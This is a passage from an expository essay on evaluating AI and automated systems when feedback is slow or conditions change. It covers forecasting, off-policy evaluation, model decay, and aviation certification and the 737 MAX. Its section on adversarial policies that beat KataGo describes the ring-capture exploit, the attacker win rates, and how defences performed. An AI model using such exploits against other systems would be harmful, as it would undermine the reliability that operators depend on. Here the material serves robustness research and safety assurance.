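| Strategies tested | t needed to keep the risk of a false discovery at 5% | Years for a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 to reach it |
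|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 11 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 26 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 60 |

The bar is somewhat lower if the strategies are variants of one another, because they tend to succeed or fail together. An AI system that invents and tests thousands of strategies on past prices speeds up the search but also produces more strategies that succeed by chance. The investor has to count every strategy tested, including those the system discarded.

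In 2026, several companies that build AI forecasters claimed large profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim that his company was beating the stock market by 25%, and acknowledges that this could be luck. If the company took a year to gain that lead and its annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, the t-statistic is 1.25, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2.

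A developer at the company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This claim is harder to dismiss, because at fair odds no betting strategy offers more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying one's money that much. But the press reports on winners, and if a million people had tried, as many as 18 could have succeeded without any skill.

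### Policy has few cases to learn from

A policy usually applies to a whole state or country, whose residents share an economy and go through the same recessions, so even a million of them may provide little more information than one case. Suppose 25 American states adopt a job programme and the other 25 do not. By the formula above, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the programme's effect only if it were at least 0.8 standard deviations. If changes in state unemployment have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the programme would have to lower unemployment by 0.8 points to be detected that reliably, which is a very large effect for one programme.

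The comparison is also confounded if states adopt the programme because their unemployment is rising. Some outcomes take a generation to appear. A government that expands nursery education to raise adult earnings has to wait about 20 years for the first earnings figures, and schools and jobs may have changed by then.

The limit on experiments that Narayanan and Kapoor describe applies to interest rates and wars, which no government would assign at random, but experiments are possible for smaller decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports an experiment that gave a judge computed risk scores in randomly chosen cases and withheld them in the rest. The paper describes this as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The judge made every decision, so the experiment did not let an untested system decide whether a defendant went free.

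Even a randomised policy trial can mislead if one person's treatment affects another's outcome. If trained job seekers take jobs that untrained ones would have got, the training looks effective even though total employment has not changed. Researchers can assign whole towns instead of individuals, but then they have far fewer cases to compare.

### Trials, natural experiments and old records

The best response to these difficulties is to run randomised trials on a large scale within existing services. MASAI enrolled more than 100,000 women in 20 months because Sweden was going to screen them anyway. Hospitals or schools that made random assignment routine could run many trials at the same time, so ten five-year trials would take five years instead of fifty. As with the tutoring program, this saves no time when each trial depends on the result of the one before.

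A natural experiment uses existing randomness. Suppose a court assigns cases by lot to a strict judge, who releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and a lenient judge, who releases 80. Of every 100 defendants, 6 commit a crime after release under the strict judge and 12 under the lenient one. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the extra 20 people account for the extra 6 crimes, so about 30% of them reoffend. The strict judge's records alone could not provide this estimate, because that judge would have jailed those 20 people. Neither judge's records include outcomes after release for the 20 whom both would jail.

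Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed similar methods for bail decisions and found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Researchers can therefore sometimes show that an algorithm is more accurate than experienced professionals without letting it make any decisions, although this result applies to one setting and one kind of prediction.

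Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new system would have performed from records of decisions that someone else made. If the old system chose each option with a known probability pᵢ, the estimated average outcome is

(1/n) Σ mᵢrᵢ/pᵢ

Here rᵢ is the outcome, and mᵢ is 1 if the new system would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise. Dividing by pᵢ is the same correction as in importance sampling. If a clinic gave a drug to a random 10% of its patients, each patient who got it counts ten times in the estimate of what would happen if everyone did.

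The method cannot evaluate an option that the old system never chose, because no record shows its outcome. It also works poorly for long sequences of decisions. If a treatment involves ten successive choices, each between two equally likely options, only one patient in 1,024 will have received the exact sequence that a new system recommends, so a million records would include fewer than a thousand useful ones.

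Human decisions add a further problem because nobody knows how likely a loan officer was to approve a given applicant. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) addresses this with a trial in which people make all the decisions, some with AI advice and some without. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure exactly how much the advice improves decisions, but can only give a range for how well the AI would do alone.

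With a single group of human decision makers, the width of that range is

(1 + ℓ) × Pr(people refuse and AI approves)

where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of a default. In the loan example, the probability is 10%. If ℓ is 0.2, the range is as wide as the cost of 12 defaults per 100 applicants. Using both groups in the trial narrows it, because each group approves some people the other would refuse. A lender could narrow it further by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally turn down. It would lose money on some of them, which is the price of learning.

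### AI forecasters in 2026

Forecasters also wait for outcomes, but developers can test AI systems on an enormous number of past questions with known answers. They can give a system only the news available before an event, ask for a forecast and score it at once. According to Hindustan Times, forecasting companies use this method to test changes to their systems repeatedly on the same questions, which no human can do without remembering the answers. The method fails if the model's pretraining data covers the event, so developers need recent questions or a model with an earlier training cutoff.

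This makes forecasting a good test of a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They reasoned that much of the error comes from chance in the events, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

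In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI systems matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. A 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

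These results do not yet refute the prediction. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author has worked with Preseen, points out that parity here means the two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable, and compares tournament results to exhibition matches. The Cup also covered many subjects besides geopolitics, and AIs taking three of the top five places would be unremarkable if most entrants were AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor might expect parity, since forecasters near the limit will get similar scores.

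But the prediction looks weaker now than when it was made. AI systems went from trailing the best humans to matching them within months, and they still make correctable mistakes, such as failing to read some web pages, which is at least one reason to expect further improvement. The prediction will have failed if AI systems pull clearly ahead of human teams on geopolitical questions over several tournaments. Scores that level off near those of the best humans, despite better models, would support the idea of a limit.

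The AI forecasters' success is also evidence against the strong form of the slow-feedback claim, though only for forecasting. Most of these systems are general language models with added research tools, and they became competitive without years of making real decisions. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that customers already use the systems' forecasts for trading and that one company has worked for the British government.

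A government choosing a policy needs to forecast what will happen if it adopts the policy and what will happen if it does not, but it can observe only one of those outcomes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions, about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

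A correct conditional forecast can still lead to bad decisions. Governments tend to pass stimulus packages when a recession is coming, so a forecaster may rightly expect higher unemployment if a package passes than if it does not, even if the package itself reduces unemployment. Training on resolved questions would reward the forecaster for getting this association right. A minister who treated the association as the policy's effect would make the same mistake as a doctor who read only the bottom row of the drug table.

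## Keeping evidence valid when the world or the opponent changes

A bank or hospital that has waited months for outcomes may find that they describe conditions that no longer exist. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which someone gathered evidence and those in which a system now works. Past experience can lose its value in four ways:

- The inputs change. A hospital starts treating older patients, so its diagnostic tool meets cases that were rare in its training data.
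- The relation between inputs and outcomes changes. A virus mutates, and the same symptoms now lead to a more severe illness.
- The system's own use changes people's behaviour. A navigation app recommends the fastest road, and so many drivers take it that it becomes congested, an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026).
- An opponent searches for the system's weaknesses. A fraudster varies a payment until one version gets through.

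A hospital can see that its patients are getting older as soon as they arrive, but it learns that the same symptoms now mean something different only after seeing what happens to the patients. Opponents are harder to prepare for because they look for the cases where the system fails.

### How much history to use

Suppose a bank estimates today's fraud rate by averaging the last n daily figures. If random noise in each figure has variance s², it adds s²/n to the squared error of the average. If the true rate also drifts by d per day, the figures are about n/2 days old on average, so their average is off by about dn/2. The squared error is therefore about

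s²/n + d²n²/4

Setting the derivative to zero gives s²/n² = d²n/2, so the error is lowest when

n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

If the daily figures vary by about 10 frauds per 100,000 payments around the true rate, and that rate rises by 0.1 a day, the best length of history to use is (2 × 100/0.01)^(1/3), or about 27 days.

| Days averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
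| 7 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 27 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 365 | 0.5 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

A year of data gives a much worse estimate than a week of data, because after 27 days each extra day adds more error through drift than it removes through averaging. More payments per day reduce the error, but slowly. With eight times as many, the bank could halve its error, and the best length of history to use would shrink to two weeks.

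Delay is more damaging. If customers take 60 days to report fraud, the fraud rate will have changed by 6 per 100,000 by the time the newest figure is complete. The lowest error the bank can achieve rises from 2.4 to about 7, and even with unlimited payments it would not fall below 6.

The formula assumes a plain average and a steady drift. An analyst could correct for the drift by fitting a trend line, but the correction would be wrong if the drift changed direction.

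### What happens to models left unchanged

Published F1 scores for programs that detect Android malware (malicious software) reached 0.99 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of malware a program catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that such scores were inflated, partly because researchers mixed old and new apps before dividing them into training and test sets. A detector could therefore learn from malware that appeared after the apps it was tested on.

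Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, measured the effect with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. With all the years mixed together, two detectors scored 0.85 and 0.84. When they trained the same detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, the average scores were 0.50 and 0.49. The simpler detector scored 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016, and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. The other, a neural network, did better in 2016 but no better overall.

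Some kinds of malware change more slowly. A detector for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files averaged 0.97, though over only ten weeks. Android itself also changed during the study, so the results do not show how much of the decline came from criminals deliberately evading detection.

Models can also get worse when nobody is trying to fool them. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of past data and tested it on later data, repeating this from many starting dates. Performance declined as the models aged in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. The deployments were simulated, and the 91% includes both gradual and sudden declines.

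Some models worked well for a year and then failed suddenly, even though the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes. On the same weather data, a neural network failed this way while a simpler linear model stayed accurate. Using only recent data did not always solve the problem. When the researchers trained a weather model on three months of data instead of a year, its errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher. The history formula leaves out such seasonal cycles.

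More recently, *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* tested models that look for neck fractures in radiology reports. The training reports came from 2017 and the test reports from 2018 to 2022, when patients' ages, the share of patients with fractures and the reports' vocabulary had all changed. With standard training, a small model had an average F1 score of 0.62 and a larger one 0.87. A modified training method raised these to 0.75 and 0.89 and made the scores steadier across periods. A developer can therefore make a model less sensitive to change before release, although the small model's low score may be due as much to its limited ability as to the age of its training data.

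### Predictions that change the outcome

Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) builds on results from the 1950s by the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon.

Suppose 40% of a group of patients will deteriorate without early treatment, which halves the risk. Doctors treat twice the share that a tool's risk score suggests, so a score of 40% leads them to treat 80% of the group. If the score is p, the share who deteriorate is

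0.4(1 − p)

When the tool gives patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, only 24% do because doctors act on the warning, so the tool looks wrong. If engineers retrain it on the new records, it gives a score of 24%. Doctors then treat fewer patients, and 30% deteriorate. After more rounds of retraining, the score and the share who deteriorate both settle at about 29%.

The tool is now accurate, but doctors are treating only 57% of the group. A score of 50% would have led them to treat everyone, and only 20% would have deteriorated. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence events, but also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. A hospital therefore has to monitor patient outcomes as well as the tool's accuracy.

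### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Vast simulated experience can fail to make a program reliable against an opponent, even in Go, where the rules never change and a program can practise against itself as much as its makers can afford. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an attacker to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but the attacker itself lost to human amateurs.

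The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the ring. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

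In self-play, KataGo faced only opponents that played as it did. If such a ring of stones came up once in a million of those games, misplaying it would hardly affect KataGo's average results. But an attacker can try to create one in every game. The rule of three is limited in the same way. After 300 cases without a failure, a hospital can be confident that failures are rare in similar cases, but not in cases that an opponent has designed.

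KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the retrained versions. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing power as before. The new attacker won 47% of games against that version, even when KataGo searched more deeply.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: more practice on ring positions, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network.

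| Version of the Go program | Positions searched per move | Games won by the best attacker tested |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

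The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with little compute won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The program also nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against. However, new attackers kept finding variants of the ring that a person would consider nearly the same position.

These results are strong evidence that self-play can leave a program unreliable against an opponent who studies it. They do not show that real use would have worked better than self-play. People had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses until their deliberate search found them.

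### New cities and software updates

When insurers set prices for driverless cars, they have to decide how far an old safety record still applies in a new city or after a software update. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies a standard insurance tool, the credibility weight:

Z = w/(w + K)

Here w is the mileage in a city, and K is the random variation within cities divided by the true variation between them. The insurer's estimate is Z times the city's own crash rate plus (1 − Z) times the average for all cities. Jang used 648 Waymo crashes, regardless of fault, from June 2025 to April 2026 and an estimated 116 million miles, for an overall rate of 5.59 crashes per million miles.

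| City | Million miles | Own crash rate | Weight Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half of the estimate only after that much driving. This is very cautious, since San Francisco's 254 crashes would be enough to estimate its crash rate to within about 12% if chance were the only source of variation. The weights are low because Jang's measure of random variation also includes differences between software versions and periods.

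A new city has no record of its own, so Jang tried giving more weight to experience from cities with similar roads, pedestrian traffic and past crashes. Boston, for example, most resembles San Francisco. Even with this weighting, the 95% range was 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles for Boston and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami.

The central estimates for new cities, from 0.7 to 1.2, are lower than the rate in any of the four cities because Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. Including it would multiply the estimates by about six, which would put Boston's at about 7, close to San Francisco's rate. Jang also predicted each city's crashes using only data from the others. The predictions were far better when rates could differ between cities than when a single rate was assumed, but the similarity measure did not detectably improve them. Jang calculates that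 detecting a benefit would take about twelve cities.

Similar reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much of a safety record survives a software update. A record of N crashes measures the crash rate with a relative variance of about 1/N. If updates typically change the rate by a share u, they add u² to the variance. As evidence about the new version, the old record is then worth only

1/(1/N + u²)

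crashes. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 182 injury crashes, three of them serious. If an update typically changes the rate by 20%, the 182 crashes are worth about 22 after one update, and the three serious ones about 2.7. If the typical change is only 5%, the 182 are still worth about 125. An update therefore destroys much of a precise record but little of one that was weak to begin with.

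Researchers cannot determine u from public data, because about 99% of the crash records Jang used have the same version label. The formula also understates the danger of a rare update that introduces a serious fault, as Waymo's school bus update did.

### When defenders gain from change

Defenders can also adapt, and they can get ahead of attackers by retraining quickly and sharing monitoring. Kan and colleagues tested retraining a detector by adding newly labelled apps to its training data each month. When they could label only some of the apps, they chose those for which the detector's predictions were least certain.

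| Apps labelled over four years | Average score, simpler detector | Average score, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1,993 (1%) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 10,052 (5%) | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 50,355 (25%) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 201,490 (all) | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1% of the apps produced nearly half the benefit of labelling them all, and labelling 25% produced about nine-tenths. That 25% was 35 apps a day, and Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 a day by hand. A company that sees many more new apps than the study's sample might need to label more.

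The Go experiments also give defenders some hope, because in the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to beat them. The attackers had the advantage of training against a fixed program, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying a defence that updates while an attacker is still learning.

Sharing reports can speed up such a defence. Suppose a new scam hits each bank twice a day, and analysts need 20 confirmed cases to recognise it. A bank working alone needs ten days, while 50 banks that share reports need about five hours. If an update takes two days and fraudsters change their method every week, the lone bank is always too late, but the group can block each scam for nearly five days out of seven. But sharing doesn't help if customers take 60 days to notice the fraud, because the scam will have ended before anyone reports it.

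Defenders therefore gain when they learn about outcomes and update their systems faster than attackers find new methods. One victim's report protects the next only if attackers reuse the same method. Using the same system in many places can help attackers, because an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. Different systems can also share a weakness, and people used the ring trick to beat several Go programs.

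Hospitals often lack such quick feedback. By the sample-size formula n = 16σ²/δ², detecting that a tool's failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2% takes about 2,400 cases with known outcomes from before the change and as many from after it. At 100 cases a day, a hospital would need 24 days to collect the later cases, plus the wait for their outcomes. Ten such hospitals could collect them in two or three days if the same change affected them all. Monitoring only the inputs would be quicker, but Vela and colleagues found that models can fail without any obvious change in the data.

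Automatic retraining can also erase what a model learned earlier, and Vela and colleagues note that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid it. Each update makes earlier evidence less informative, and these losses add up. If Waymo released twelve monthly updates that each typically changed the injury crash rate by 5%, its 182 injury crashes would provide only about as much evidence about the latest version as 28 crashes involving that version. The fleet would, however, gather new evidence during the year.

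## Approving automation step by step: the aviation precedent

Aviation regulators routinely approve systems against a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That target is far too strict to verify by testing alone, as Butler and Finelli showed for software. Regulators therefore accept evidence about a system's parts and design, then widen its permitted use in stages, much as Waymo does.

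### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure during the Concorde programme, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). They estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, such as losing all flight controls, and divided the allowance equally among them, so each kind could happen no more than once in a billion hours.

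Less severe failures may happen more often. The last column applies the rule of three to each limit.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate allowed per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to prove it by testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
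| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | about 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Besides meeting the numerical limit, an aircraft must be designed so that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also rejects a calculated rate of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

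### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers can test a part that fails once in 100,000 hours, and they can combine such parts. If two such parts fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Engineers also examine what each part's failure would do to the aircraft, and which combinations of failures could cause each possible disaster.

Some failures disable both channels at once. If p is the failure rate of one channel and β is the share of failures that hit both, the chance of losing both is about

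βp + p²

| Share of failures that hit both channels | Chance of losing both in an hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in a million |
| All | 1 in 100,000 |

To meet the target of one in a billion, at most one failure in about 11,000 may be shared. Showing this from records alone would take about 33,000 failures without a shared one, or more than 3 billion hours of operation. Manufacturers therefore have to argue for independence mainly from engineering. The FAA expects them to check whether equipment in the same part of the aircraft could fail together, whether a fire or bird strike could disable several systems, and whether one mistake in design or maintenance could affect every channel.

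In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. The crew shut down one engine when its oil pressure fell. After the other two failed, the crew restarted the first and landed safely in Miami. Having three engines offered little protection because the mechanics had made the same mistake on each one.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. If it fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5% chance that it is already broken when the main channel fails. The chance of losing both is then about 1 in 20 million per hour instead of 1 in 10 billion. So the safety analysis often determines how frequently mechanics must check a part.

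### Controlling software development

Duplicating a computer does not protect against software bugs, because both copies contain the same bugs. Using separately written programs helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave the same specification to 27 programmers or teams and ran each program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

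DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software, governs how companies develop it. The standard has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and level D has 26. Developers must trace every line of code to a written requirement and test every requirement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if software opens the thrust reversers only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse, the tests must show that the reversers open when both conditions are met and stay closed when only one is.

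None of this measures a failure rate. The belief that level A software is good enough for a system with a one-in-a-billion failure limit is based on engineering judgement and a good service record.

### Automatic landing

In June 1965, a British European Airways Trident landed at Heathrow with passengers on board while its autopilot controlled the final levelling-off. The pilots could see the runway and take over. In January 1969, a Caravelle of the French airline Air Inter landed passengers automatically in fog near Paris. British Tridents followed in the 1970s, and regulators gradually lowered the visibility limits as systems improved. The table lists approximate modern limits.

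| Category | Height by which the pilot must see the runway or its lights | Minimum visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 550 metres |
| II | 100 feet | 300 metres |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or no such height | 175 metres |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or no such height | 75 metres |

The British target was at most one fatal accident in 10 million automatic landings, about ten times better than pilots were thought to achieve. Each lower decision height required stronger evidence that the system could survive a failure close to the ground. In category II, a pilot can abandon the landing or take over at 100 feet. With no decision height, the system has to finish the landing even after a fault, so the Trident used three channels, two of which could outvote a faulty third. Engineers also simulated many landings in varied winds and compared the results with real touchdowns.

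Airlines also had to gain experience. Under later European rules, a newcomer had to operate an aircraft type for six months in category I before moving to category II or IIIA, and for another six months before moving to IIIB. For decision heights below 50 feet, it also had to complete at least 100 landings with the system. A hundred successes show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, so these landings could reveal a gross fault but could not prove that the system met the target.

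Landings in clear weather were good evidence of how the autopilot would perform in fog because it followed radio beams. Fog blocks a pilot's view but hardly changes those signals. Clear-weather landings would be weaker evidence for a learned system that lands by camera, since fog would change its inputs.

### Twin-engine flights far from airports

The rules for extended operations, known as ETOPS, are the clearest case of regulators granting permission on the basis of service experience. From 1953, US rules generally required twin-engine airliners to stay close enough to an airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. The FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988 for aircraft whose engines had proved reliable enough. A 2007 rule allowed longer diversions.

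If λ is the rate at which each engine shuts down and t is the diversion time in hours, the chance per flight hour that one engine fails and the other then fails independently before landing is about

2λ²t

| Longest diversion | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines independently, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
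| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 910 million |

The permitted shutdown rate falls faster than the diversion time grows, so the calculated risk goes down even as the flights become more remote.

The usual requirement was 250,000 engine hours of service across all airlines using that combination of aircraft and engine. At the shutdown rate allowed for 120-minute approval, those hours would include about 12 shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate. Proving a double-failure rate of 1 in 100 million directly would take 300 million flight hours, about 2,400 times as much flying. The indirect estimate depends on the engines failing independently, so ETOPS maintenance rules restrict having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one visit.

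By 1995, manufacturers could get a twin-engine aircraft approved for routes far from any airport before it entered service. Boeing's 777 began carrying passengers that June, already approved to fly routes up to 180 minutes, at single-engine speed, from a suitable airport. Boeing had studied what caused engine shutdowns on earlier aircraft, designed against those causes, and flown about 1,000 test flights that imitated airline use. This evidence took the place of years of airline service with the 777, but engineers knew which faults to remove because those faults had already appeared on earlier twin-engine aircraft.

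### How the process failed on the 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people. By a rough estimate, the fleet had flown a million hours by then, so the accident rate was around 2,000 times the target rate for catastrophic failures.

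Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS as major or hazardous, depending on the manoeuvre, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. Those classes, unlike the catastrophic class, allow a system to depend on a single sensor if it is reliable enough. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft without fully revising the safety analysis.

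Feedback came before the first crash but did not prevent it. A day earlier, a different crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft had encountered the same fault and recovered with help from an off-duty pilot. After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime, but it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair.

More test hours without a failure would not necessarily have exposed the errors, which concerned classification, human behaviour and the handling of a design change. On instruction from Congress, the FAA asked manufacturers to document failures and pilots' response times more clearly, but it still considers a numerical estimate of crew errors unfeasible. The same problem could affect any AI system whose safety depends on a person noticing its mistakes.

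### What learned systems lack

Software standards rely on written requirements that engineers can trace to each line of code. But according to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the designer of a neural network cannot trace its thousands of weights to requirements, and may be unable to identify all the ways it can go wrong. Coverage tests are also much less useful for neural networks, because a network may run the same multiplications and additions for every input. A single test can therefore execute all its code without showing how it would handle any other input.

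It is also harder to justify multiplying failure rates, because two networks trained on similar data may fail on the same unusual scene, just as several Go programs lost to the same trick. Engineers would have to measure how often the networks fail together, and confirming a very low joint rate runs into the original testing problem.

Aviation designs are fairly stable, and a manufacturer that changes one must reassess how the change affects the safety analysis. The FAA expects to treat a trained model that stays fixed in use in much the same way, with each new version going through safety checks. A system that keeps learning in flight has no fixed version to approve, and the FAA leaves such systems mainly to research.

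Of aviation's practices, shared incident reporting should be the easiest for other fields to adopt. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which US pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses, so airlines can learn from one another's close calls. Driverless-car companies report crashes to NHTSA but have no comparable shared record of near misses.

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by having conventional software monitor the learned system and take over when necessary. If a learned controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such command in a million, one dangerous command will go uncorrected per billion hours. Showing that the monitor is this good takes about 3 million realistic tests without a miss, which simulation might supply. The FAA asks why a backup that is safe shouldn't be used all the time.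 One answer is that it might be safe but unhelpful, for example by always abandoning the landing. The method works only if engineers can define danger well enough for a monitor to recognise it.

### Aviation rules for machine learning in 2026

Machine learning has already helped engineers design collision-avoidance software, but regulators have no complete method for approving learned systems in the most critical roles. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft standard from the two industry bodies' joint committee, which began work in 2019 and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The draft covers only models trained on labelled examples and fixed before use, and only up to assurance level C, which corresponds to major failures. For failures of that severity, 300,000 hours of testing could be enough, and 100 airliners would fly that many hours in a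 year. The draft does not cover more severe failures, for which aviation most needs a substitute for testing.

In November 2025, the European aviation safety agency EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and that EASA wanted to allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that acts under human oversight, and AI that operates with little or no human intervention in real time. Its draft guidance of June 2026 was the first to cover the third category, and EASA took comments on it until August. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for particular parts of aviation.

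The FAA has no separate rulebook for AI. It plans to apply existing rules where it can, agree on evidence project by project, and start with uses where failure does little harm. In 2024, the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for fixed models in highly critical uses within three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

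### Safety cases and agreed changes

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, adapts aviation's approach to vehicles without a human driver. The company writes a safety case, and an independent assessor looks for gaps in it. The standard doesn't set a required mileage or crash rate, but the company must choose measurements that would show if a claim is false. For example, a company that claims its cars stop for school buses could count each time one passes a bus whose stop arm is out. A single such event would be evidence against the claim long before injury statistics changed.

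A safety case makes assumptions easier to examine, but a well-organised argument can still rely on a false one. Boeing's argument, for example, relied on a false assumption about pilots. The value of a safety case depends on whether the assessor has the expertise and independence to reject it.

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve certain changes to medical AI in advance. In guidance finalised in 2024, the agency asks manufacturers to list the changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their risks. A company could then retrain its scan-reading software on images from a new scanner and, if the update passed the agreed tests, release it without another application.

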